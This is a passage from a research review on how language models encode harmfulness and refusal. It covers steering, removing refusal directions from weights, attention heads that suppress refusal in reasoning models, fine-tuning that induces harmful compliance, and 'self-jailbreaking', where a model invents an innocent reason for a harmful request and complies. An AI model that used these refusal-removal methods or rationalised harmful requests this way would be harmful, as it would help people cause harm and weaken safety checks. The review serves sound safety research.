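Models may also represent different categories of harm along different directions. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for several categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions, while the corresponding average for its refusal direction was 0.89. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" for 100% of the harmful queries in that category. Subtracting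 the political campaigning direction instead did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. A test that steers along one general direction may therefore underestimate the role of harm signals.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some manipulated prompts lower the refusal score and leave the harm score high, while persuasive rewording can lower both.

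### Fine-tuning and Latent Guard

If the two signals are separate, training should be able to change a model's responses without changing its harm scores. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant responses. The models then began to accept harmful instructions that were not in the training data, but the harm scores of those instructions hardly changed. In these models, a high harm score before the response would have been a poor predictor of refusal.

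Fine-tuning did not erase the refusal direction. At the last token of the template, the researchers compared harmless and harmful instructions that the fine-tuned models accepted. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations to harmless instructions still caused refusals, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. If this token encoded only the model's decision to accept or refuse, the two groups should have had similar activations. The token probably also carries information about the query, or the fine-tuned model responds differently to the same information.

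Because the harm score was stable, Zhao and colleagues proposed using it as a filter, which they call Latent Guard. It computes the two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags any query with a positive harm score. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 on queries that each chat model had handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage of these queries that each filter classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

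| Queries | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

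Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. But it missed more than 40% of the plainly worded harmful queries that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted. If the harm score is a fair measure of recognition, these models failed to recognise the harm in a large share of those queries.

Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92.6% of the safe inputs and 47.2% of the unsafe ones, while the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard classified 80.1% and 34.0% correctly. The Llama 2 version detected 72.7% of the unsafe inputs but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones. Across the eight harm categories of the OpenAI Moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, compared with 50% to 94% for Llama Guard 3.

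Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50 sexual texts, raised the Qwen2 version's range to 83–95%. The model's hidden states therefore contained enough information to classify most of these texts, but the original centres captured it poorly. A low harm score can result from the researchers choosing unsuitable examples rather than from the model failing to recognise harm.

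### What refusal depends on in other model families

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) examined what information refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. It compared a harmfulness direction with a broader set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text.

The main experiment used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly. It replaced part of the hidden state for one request with the corresponding part for the other. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction and along a separate direction for moral judgement. Replacing all the information under study gave the full effect, and replacing only certain directions gave a fraction of it:

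| Model | Share of refusal effect from the harmfulness direction | Share of refusal effect from the moral directions | Share of judgement effect from the moral directions | Reported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 | Refusal depends on harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 | Indeterminate |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | Refusal depends on broad moral content |

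In OLMo, adding more moral directions increased the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once it was about as large as the effect of the single harmfulness direction. In Llama, the moral directions affected refusal about as much as judgement. The difference between the models in the table is somewhat exaggerated because the OLMo values come from layer 16 and the Llama values from layer 12. At layer 12 in OLMo, the moral directions account for 0.43 of the refusal effect and 0.53 of the judgement effect.

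The conclusion about OLMo needs two further qualifications. The harmfulness direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and the sample of 42 pairs is small. In the one direct test of the gap between judgement and refusal, the difference was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. By the study's own estimate, a conclusive test would need about 140 pairs.

This experiment did not include GPT-OSS-20B. During that model's reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the moral directions after harm was removed from them. Reblitz-Richardson classes the model's refusal as dependent on harm, but only on this correlational evidence. The model's decision could also change during reasoning. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests, and inserting an argument that a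 request was acceptable made it comply with 6 of 10 harmful ones (5 of 10 in a repeat).

Removing the refusal direction from the models' weights also affected model families differently. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo and from 100% to 0% in Qwen, with little change in the accuracy of their moral judgements. In Llama, refusal fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and moral judgement accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions left Llama's accuracy at about 74.7%, so its refusal direction appears to be entangled with moral judgement. In GPT-OSS, removing a single direction could not eliminate refusal without making the output incoherent, and the best result with coherent output changed only 4% of refusals.

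These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate in Llama models, because moral judgement is broader than harmfulness. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, also reports the separation in five model families. But the OLMo and Llama results suggest that refusal depends on different information in different models, so a harm score that predicts refusal in one family may not predict it in another.

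### Steering strength, extraction and model size

The result of a steering experiment can depend on the steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply-inversion task with two models, and the harmfulness direction changed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. An earlier attempt had found no effect, apparently because the steering was too weak. But when Reblitz-Richardson retested Llama at matched strengths, with a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction changed no answers and pushed the model slightly towards "safe" instead. The replication therefore supports a causal role for harmfulness only in Qwen.

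The right steering strength varies between models. Joad and colleagues searched for the smallest strength that produced at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts without too much over-refusal, and settled on 100 for their Gemma model and 2.5 for a Llama model. Part of this difference may reflect the length of the models' hidden-state vectors. Very strong steering can produce hidden states that no real query would, and the model's response to those is weak evidence about how it normally works.

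The effect of ablating a harm direction also depends on the layer. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), ablation at the most effective layer reduced refusal from about 94% to 60%, while ablation at an early or late layer reduced it by only 5 to 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the harm signal contributes to refusal, although the researchers judged only the first 50 tokens of each response. Most refusals remained, so the model must also have used other information or a copy of the signal elsewhere.

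Removing the same direction can raise or lower refusal, depending on the method. Removing OLMo's refusal direction from the weights eliminated refusal, but removing it from the hidden states at a single layer raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of the responses to 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. Removing five random directions changed none, so the refusal direction clearly affects refusal, but it doesn't simply turn it on or off.

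A direction's name can also be misleading, because what the direction represents depends on the queries and tokens used to compute it. At the last token of the instruction in GPT-OSS, the refusal and harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, largely because Reblitz-Richardson computed them from overlapping sets of queries. Punctuation could also confound results at that position. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the token that ended the instruction explained the scores along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The ending token could explain some of the clustering, but it could not easily explain the reply-inversion results on its own.

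A direction computed from harmful queries may also affect the wording of a model's refusals more than whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) computed the difference between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's hidden states on harmful and normal prompts, then added it to the hidden states while the model responded to prompts about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words about unsafe content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the figure was between 1.13 and 2.16.

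A large angle between two directions also doesn't prove that they belong to independent mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026). They also showed that two directions can interact through the model's later, nonlinear computations even if the angle between them is large. The low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is therefore much weaker evidence of separate signals than their opposite effects in the reply-inversion task.

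Evidence on larger models is scarce. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not try to separate it from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and caution that their findings may not hold for larger ones. Reblitz-Richardson extended reply inversion to 14 billion parameters, but again only in instruction-tuned models. Neither of the last two studies tried reply inversion on the R1 distillations, so it is unknown whether adding the harmfulness direction would make those models refuse more often.

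## Following the signal through a reasoning model's thinking

Different studies have found evidence that a reasoning model's response is settled before its thinking begins, partway through it, or in the last tokens before the answer. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different signals in mostly different models.

### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues found evidence of a late change. They trained an outcome probe, a logistic regression that predicts from a hidden state whether the model will refuse, rather than whether the query is harmful. Its output, the refusal score, is the estimated probability of refusal.

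The probe was trained on the last layer's hidden state at only one position, the final token of the template that closes the thinking. The refusal examples were AdvBench queries the model had refused, identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens of the response. The compliance examples came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. With 256 examples, the probe was over 95% accurate on held-out data.

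The researchers then computed the score at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In several models that did poorly on safety benchmarks, the score on harmful queries rose gradually to a plateau, then fell abruptly at the closing template. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers. The plateau was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which did better on the benchmarks, had little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

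Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. To find the cause, they examined attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. They applied the probe's weights separately to each head's output at the cliff. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score.

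Setting the output of the most suppressive 3% of heads to zero reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%. On JailbreakBench, that rate had been 31.2% for R1-7B and 32.0% for R1-8B. Yin and colleagues counted only responses that Llama Guard 4 classed as harmful. The same two models had rates more than twice as high in a study by In and colleagues, which defined compliance more broadly.

The head experiment shows that these heads affect the response, but it gives weaker evidence about when they do so. The formula, as Yin and colleagues write it, scales a head's output at every position, so removing a head can also change what the model writes while thinking. They acknowledge that removing many heads can make the output collapse, and that models can partly compensate for missing components.

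### What the plateau may measure

In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful query and every compliant response came from an ordinary conversation. The probe could therefore have learned to detect an upcoming refusal, harmful content or the style of AdvBench.

At the closing template, the probe seems to detect something about the response. Its score falls when the model is about to fulfil a harmful query, whereas a detector of harmful content would still give that query a high score. Elsewhere in the thinking, however, the researchers applied the probe at positions it had not been trained on. A high score there may only mean that the model is writing about fraud or explosives.

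This explanation is more plausible because Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in instruction-tuned models. If a probe picked up both signals, its score could plateau while the model wrote about a harmful subject and then drop at the template, even if the model had never been about to refuse.

Yin and colleagues compared the plateau with scores on normal prompts, which were lower. A stricter comparison would use harmless queries on dangerous subjects, such as a history question about a bombing. If the score also reached a plateau on queries that the model then answered properly, the plateau could not reflect an intention to refuse.

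Scores from single tokens are also noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked a harmfulness probe through the thinking of seven reasoning models and found that its scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A sudden drop in one chain of thought may therefore mean little. Averaging over many chains of thought would mostly cancel this noise, so it doesn't explain a drop that recurs at the same place.

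### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked at the other end of the thinking in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and up to 6,750 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four guard models classified it as one.

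The researchers trained a logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of the first thinking token, after reducing it to 100 dimensions. On held-out prompts, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on refusals and on compliant responses, was 76% to 88%. When they pooled the harmful and harmless prompts, the AUC was higher, at 0.897 to 0.971, probably because the difference between the two kinds of prompt also helps predict the response.

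This probe is better suited to the question than the one that revealed the cliff, because Ri and colleagues trained it at the position where they used it and included harmful prompts that the models fulfilled and harmless prompts that the models refused. When they trained similar probes at 20 positions in the prompt, prediction was weak through most of the prompt and improved sharply at the end. This agrees with the evidence from instruction-tuned models that the last tokens before the reply matter most for refusal.

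As a control, they trained a classifier on the text of the first thinking token alone. On the pooled prompts, its AUC was 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo, 0.52 for Phi and 0.60 for GPT-OSS. The word itself carries almost no information, as expected, since a model tends to begin its thinking the same way. The control doesn't measure how much information is in the wording of the prompt, all of which the first thinking token can attend to. A text classifier trained on the prompts would be a fairer comparison.

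That comparison matters because refusal rates differed between the source datasets. For example, GPT-OSS refused 58% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 3% of those from CoCoNot. A probe could therefore predict many of the outcomes just by recognising the dataset, as the experiments on detecting a text's source suggest.

### How soon the responses agree

Ri and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the thinking changes the outcome. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each to its first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or kept it whole. They then sampled eight final responses from each version. If q is the share of these eight responses that are refusals, the continuation variance is:

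continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q)

The value for one trace is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if four refuse and four comply. Suppose six of a prompt's eight traces lead to unanimous responses, one leads to four refusals, and one leads to seven refusals. The first six contribute 0 each, the seventh contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the eighth contributes 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.4375. The average is 1.4375 / 8, or about 0.18.

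If every response were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875. In all four models, the measured value was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the thinking, and it fell further as more of the trace was kept. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20%.

The measure only partly supports this conclusion. It compares responses sampled from the same shortened trace, not responses from shorter and longer versions. If the model answers directly from the shortened trace, as the description suggests, it could always refuse after 20% of the thinking and always comply after all of it, and the continuation variance would still be 0 at both points. The average also includes prompts whose outcome was never in doubt.

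A second experiment looked at apparent deliberation in the text. Three language models labelled each sentence of the thinking as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one reversal. For each reversal, Ri and colleagues cut the trace just before and just after it, and sampled 100 responses at each point. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the responses sampled before the reversal were already on the same side.

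About 74% of reversals happened when the outcome was locked. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of reversals had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. When a reversal had a significant effect, it was usually in the direction the text suggested, so the written deliberation sometimes matters. A locked outcome was not necessarily settled before the thinking began, because earlier sentences may have locked it.

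### Turning thinking on and off

If thinking helped a model distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, enabling thinking should reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The table gives each model's error rates with thinking and the direction in which thinking changed its responses.

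| Model | Complied, harmful prompts | Refused, harmless prompts | Effect of enabling thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. In the first three models, thinking reduced over-refusal but increased harmful compliance, and in GPT-OSS it did the reverse. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

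Yin and colleagues found a similar effect in models with a cliff. When they cut the thinking short and made the model answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Thinking therefore seems to make compliance more likely in most of these models. That would be surprising if the response depended only on the first token or only on the closing template.

### The opening sentence in distilled models

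*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* measured how much a model's refusal or compliance depends on which reasoning trace it produces. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers sampled five traces, then five responses from each trace. A language model scored the responses from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

The researchers compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the standard deviation among responses from the same trace. Fixing the trace reduced the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in R1-8B, from 0.230 to 0.118 in R1-7B, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this reduction comes from the smaller samples. If every response to a prompt had a 2% chance of full compliance regardless of the trace, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.085 for 25 responses to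 0.039 for groups of five.

Some individual prompts give stronger evidence that the trace influences the response. R1-8B produced five traces for a request to explain identity theft, and the researchers sampled ten responses from each. All ten responses were fully compliant for two of the traces and refusals for the other three. This split would be extremely unlikely if the trace had no influence.

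The researchers then chose 32 prompts of this kind for R1-8B and another 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after successive sentences and, from each cut, had the model finish thinking and answer, ten times over. Responses often became consistent after the first sentence in R1-8B, but more gradually in GPT-OSS.

To test the first sentence directly, the researchers wrote it into the start of the model's thinking and sampled 15 completions. They took the sentences from R1-8B's own traces and tried them on both R1-8B and R1-7B. These are some of the average compliance scores:

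| Request | How the thinking opens | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | Trying to figure out how someone might do it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Identity theft | Someone is asking how to do it | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create" the website | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | The user is asking for the website | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Insulting comments | "I need to come up with" the comments | 0.99 | 0.93 |
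| Insulting comments | The user is asking for help with the comments | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper emphasises that similar sentences lead to different outcomes. But among its 28 published openings, the nine that describe somebody asking for the harmful content all had low scores, at most 0.07 in R1-8B and 0.15 in R1-7B. The other 19, many of which treat the request as the model's own task, scored from 0 to 0.99 in R1-8B. This fits the explanation by In and colleagues that these models tend to restate a problem and start solving it. However, the examples are few and come from prompts that the researchers selected because the trace determined the outcome.

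The researchers suggest that both distilled models inherited the link between certain openings and refusal from R1's text. They did not test the sentences on R1 itself or test openings from R1-7B on R1-8B.

They also removed refusal directions from all four models, computing them either from the tokens at the end of the prompt or from the thinking. This increased harmful compliance in every model, but less reliably than in instruction-tuned models, and it typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Because they removed each direction at every layer and token, the experiment doesn't show where in the thinking the direction matters.

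### Changes of course in the middle

In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Yong and Bach describe cases in which a model's thinking moves from objection to compliance. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B first described the request as problematic in its thinking. It then suggested, with no basis in the prompt, that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and complied.

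The researchers computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, and measured both after each sentence of the model's thinking. In a trace about a website promoting white supremacy, the harmfulness signal weakened and the compliance signal strengthened as the model suggested innocent reasons for the request. Adding the harmfulness direction back right after such a sentence could restore refusals. So in this model, the harm signal still affects the response partway through the thinking.

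Such sentences can explain only part of the compliance. On StrongREJECT, they appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases in which the models gave a harmful response. In s1.1-7B, the compliance signal was already high at the last token of the prompt. At the same point, the signal was strongly negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen model from which s1.1-7B was trained. Training on reasoning therefore made the model more inclined to comply even before it wrote any thinking.

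These models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them whether the StrongREJECT prompts were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases where a model invented a justification, it had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its thinking.

### Early decision or late drop?

The strongest evidence for an early decision comes from first-token probes on four models, two of which belong to the Phi and Qwen3 families, where Yin and colleagues saw little or no cliff. The response may therefore be settled early in some models and late in others. A model without a cliff isn't necessarily safe, since Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used.

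Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because R1-8B appears in both studies. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart eventual refusals and eventual compliances are at each point in the thinking, using a Fisher discriminant ratio:

J = (distance between the two average hidden states)² / (total variance within the two groups)

In R1-8B and eight other models, J was high at the first thinking token, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. Yin and colleagues saw almost the opposite in models with a cliff, where refusal scores were high in the middle and dropped at the end.

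The two curves are compatible because a refusal score measures the level of a signal, while J measures the gap between traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance. If a harmful subject raises the score equally in both groups, the score can stay high while J is low. At the closing template, the score drops for requests the model is about to fulfil, so the gap widens. This would explain both curves if the plateau reflects harmful content rather than an intention to refuse.

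J can also fall because the total variance rises, even if the two averages stay the same distance apart. If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 8, J is 2² / 8 = 0.5. If the variance rises to 40 because the traces have moved on to different subjects, J falls to 0.1. The low values in the middle are therefore not evidence that the model no longer represents its likely response.

Early prediction doesn't rule out a late change either. If certain heads reliably suppress refusal at the closing template for some kinds of query, a probe at the first thinking token could learn to recognise those queries and predict compliance, even though the suppression comes thousands of tokens later. Ri and colleagues describe their results as complementing those of Yin and colleagues.

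A first-token probe also can't explain why the same query sometimes leads to different responses. All traces for a query have almost the same hidden state at that point, so the probe gives them almost the same score. For the identity theft request, either prediction would be wrong for at least two of R1-8B's five traces. The opening sentence of each trace explains those differences better.

For the R1 distillations, the evidence favours the view that the query makes one response more likely and the first sentences of the thinking often settle the uncertain cases. The drop at the end may then be where the probe begins to detect a response that was already likely. This reading is tentative because the head experiment does not rule out that the closing template can still reverse the outcome.

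### An experiment to decide between them

The most useful test would compare refusals and compliances for the same harmful query. Researchers could sample many traces for each query from models with a cliff, such as R1-7B and R1-8B, and from models without one, and keep the queries that led to both refusals and compliances. They would train a separate probe at each position in the thinking to predict the outcome, and test it on new queries. For each query, they would calculate how often a trace that ends in refusal scores higher than one that ends in compliance.

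Because both traces in each pair come from the same query, the probe could not use the subject or the source dataset to tell them apart. This AUC should be close to 0.5 at the first thinking token. It should rise soon afterwards if the opening sentences determine the outcome, but stay near 0.5 until the last few tokens if the closing template does. Plotting the refusal score of Yin and colleagues for the same traces would show whether its plateau differs between refusals and compliances.

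A second step would test for late suppression directly. Researchers would keep the written thinking fixed and remove the suppressive heads only at the closing template, with randomly chosen heads as a comparison. If the model then refused queries it had previously fulfilled, the heads would have been blocking refusal at the closing template, after the thinking had ended. If it still complied, but removing the same heads only during the thinking restored refusals, the heads would have been preventing refusal by changing the thinking.

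## How well recognition predicts the response

How well a harm score predicts refusal depends on whether researchers compare models, kinds of harm, or individual queries. The score explains almost none of the difference in refusal between models, because nearly all models detect harm very well on the usual tests. Models often assist even with kinds of harm they can identify. For queries put to the same model, the score somewhat predicts which ones the model will refuse, but much less well than many published AUCs suggest.

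### Comparing models

Detection of harm varies too little between the models in these studies to explain the large differences in how often they comply. In the 13-model comparison by In and colleagues, both groups detected harm almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models complied at high rates. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Probes on all four separated harmful from harmless queries with an AUC of at least 0.99. Three of the models refused 98% to 100% of plainly worded harmful queries, but the fourth, SmolLM2, refused only 63%.

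This doesn't mean that recognition plays no part in refusal, because an AUC contains no information about the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, a model that refused every query above a threshold fulfilled 28% of harmful queries at an AUC of 0.98. Moving the threshold changes that rate considerably:

| Harmless queries refused | Harmful queries fulfilled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 28% |
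| 0.1% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 79% |

In a test with 250 harmless queries, a model with either threshold from the last two rows would most likely refuse none of them, so the two rows would look the same. Yet in every row, the harm score alone determines the response.

Comparing queries, unlike comparing models, can show whether the model refuses when the harm score passes a threshold or refuses regardless of the score. If there is a threshold, every harmful query that the model refuses has a higher score than every harmful query it fulfils. If the score is irrelevant, the two groups have similar scores.

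### Comparing kinds of harm

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters on 20 scenarios for each of seven kinds of wrongdoing. Every scenario had two versions. One asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, for example from an auditor's point of view. The other asked for help committing the harm and avoiding detection. Each model responded to each version three times.

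The language model Gemma 3 27B scored the responses on scales from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a model as identifying the harm if its response to the first version scored at least 4 for identification, and as assisting if its response to the second scored at least 3 for harmful guidance. For each kind of harm, the last column of the table gives the share of the 100 model-scenario pairs that met both conditions, which Bugaud calls hypocrisy.

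| Kind of harm | Responses that assisted | Pairs that identified the harm and assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The reasoning model, R1-32B, followed the same pattern as the others, assisting with 27% of trafficking requests and 92% of surveillance requests. Failure to recognise harm can't explain most of the assistance with surveillance, because the models had identified the harm in at least 79% of those pairs.

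The trafficking figure is harder to interpret. Bugaud concludes that models which recognise trafficking almost never assist with it, but 4% is the share of all pairs in which the model both recognised trafficking and assisted. This would strongly support the conclusion if the models had recognised trafficking in all 100 pairs, but not if they had recognised it in only 40, because they would then have assisted in 10% of those.

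A more basic problem is that the two versions are different texts, and the first indicates that there is a harm to identify. A model may list the civil-liberties problems of a surveillance system for an auditor, yet fail to recognise them when a city official asks for the system's architecture. Bugaud found that the requests about surveillance and scientific fraud tended to combine engineering language with a claim to an official role, while requests in the four areas with the lowest compliance mostly named the harm in plain criminal-legal terms. The harm may therefore have been harder to recognise in the requests that the models fulfilled most often. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a verdict on the same request that the model answers.

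The scores also need checking by people, which Bugaud names as the study's most significant limitation. Gemma 3 27B was both the judge and one of the five models tested. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rescored 140 responses and agreed with the first on compliance 94.9% of the time, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

Models may also recognise several kinds of harm but refuse only the most serious. In the United States, trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and election manipulation all have dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies, while surveillance and scientific fraud do not. Within labour exploitation, the models never assisted with exploiting migrants but assisted with 84.4% of requests for monitoring workers. A score for severity could predict such differences even if a yes-or-no classification labelled every request harmful. The link between refusal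 and criminal law is only suggestive, since Bugaud observed it in seven areas chosen partly because they differ in how the law treats them.

The kind of harm accounted for 36% of the variance between model-scenario pairs, and the model for 15%. Differences between scenarios with the same kind of harm accounted for another 26%. The remaining 24% came from particular combinations of model and scenario, and probably also from chance, because the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next.

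Bugaud repeated the test on five commercial models through GitHub's Copilot coding tool. Average compliance was much lower, ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest rates. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so these figures don't show how the models would respond by themselves.

### Why pooled figures mislead

The most direct test compares the queries one model refuses with those it fulfils. Its result depends heavily on whether the researchers include harmless queries.

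Suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, and the harm score ranks every harmful query above every harmless one. The model answers all the harmless queries and refuses 50 of the harmful ones, chosen at random. To find the harm score's AUC for predicting refusal, pair each refused query with each of the 150 answered ones. The refused query scores higher than all 100 harmless queries and, on average, higher than half of the 50 answered harmful ones:

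AUC = (100 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 150 = 0.83

Among the harmful queries alone, the AUC is 0.5, so the score does not predict which of them the model will refuse. The AUC of 0.83 arises only because the model never refuses a harmless query. Adding more harmless queries raises it further. With 900 harmless queries, the AUC is (900 + 25) / 950 = 0.97, although the model still chooses at random which harmful queries to refuse.

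The same score predicts harmful answers as well as it predicts refusals. To predict harmful answers, the 50 fulfilled harmful queries replace the 50 refused ones in the calculation, and the AUC is again 0.83.

Researchers therefore need the AUC among harmful queries only. This AUC would be below 1 even if a threshold on the model's internal signal determined every response, because a measured harm score only approximates that signal. Kwon found that the harm score predicted refusal with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.72 among harmful prompts with mixed outcomes.

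Mishra and colleagues asked whether a harm score adds anything to the model's own refusals. They set each score's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless queries as the model refused, then counted how many harmful ones it caught. The models refused 32% of the reworded harmful queries in this study, so a score had to catch more than 32% to be an improvement. If h_ref is the share it catches of the harmful queries that the model refused, and h_ans the share of those that the model answered, the condition is:

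0.32 × h_ref + 0.68 × h_ans > 0.32

A score that catches 80% of the refused queries would meet that standard by catching just over 9% of the answered ones. This should be easy if models generally recognise the harmful queries they answer. Yet Mishra and colleagues conclude that faithful monitors of the hidden states work no better than the models' own behaviour at a matched false-alarm rate. The hidden states may therefore give little usable warning when a model complies with a query reworded to get past refusal.

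### Crossing recognition with refusal

When recognition is a yes-or-no verdict, it can combine with refusal in four ways. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, a study of models that take images as well as text, use these names:

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognises the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Model does not recognise the harm | Blind refusal | Deflection |

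With text queries, the last cell would also contain ordinary compliance by a model that has missed the harm.

Researchers need all four counts to tell whether recognition predicts refusal. Suppose that two models each recognise the harm in 90 of 100 harmful queries, and that each refuses 50:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and refused | 50 | 45 |
| Recognised but not refused | 40 | 45 |
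| Not recognised but refused | 0 | 5 |
| Neither recognised nor refused | 10 | 5 |

Model A refuses 56% of the queries it recognises as harmful and none of the others. Model B refuses 50% of each group, so its recognition doesn't predict refusal. The two models have the same overall rates of recognition and refusal, and similar counts of informed compliance. Bugaud's hypocrisy rate measures only informed compliance, as does the rate of about 5% that Yang and colleagues found for two models, so neither can show how much recognition changes the chance of refusal.

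Llorente-Saguer observed that informed compliance, in which a model recognises harm but complies anyway, needs a different fix from compliance in which the model doesn't recognise the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, suggests more or better safety data where the harm signal is lost, and repairing the link between signal and response where the signal is present but unused. The researchers tried to tell these cases apart with a probe, but withdrew the attempt.

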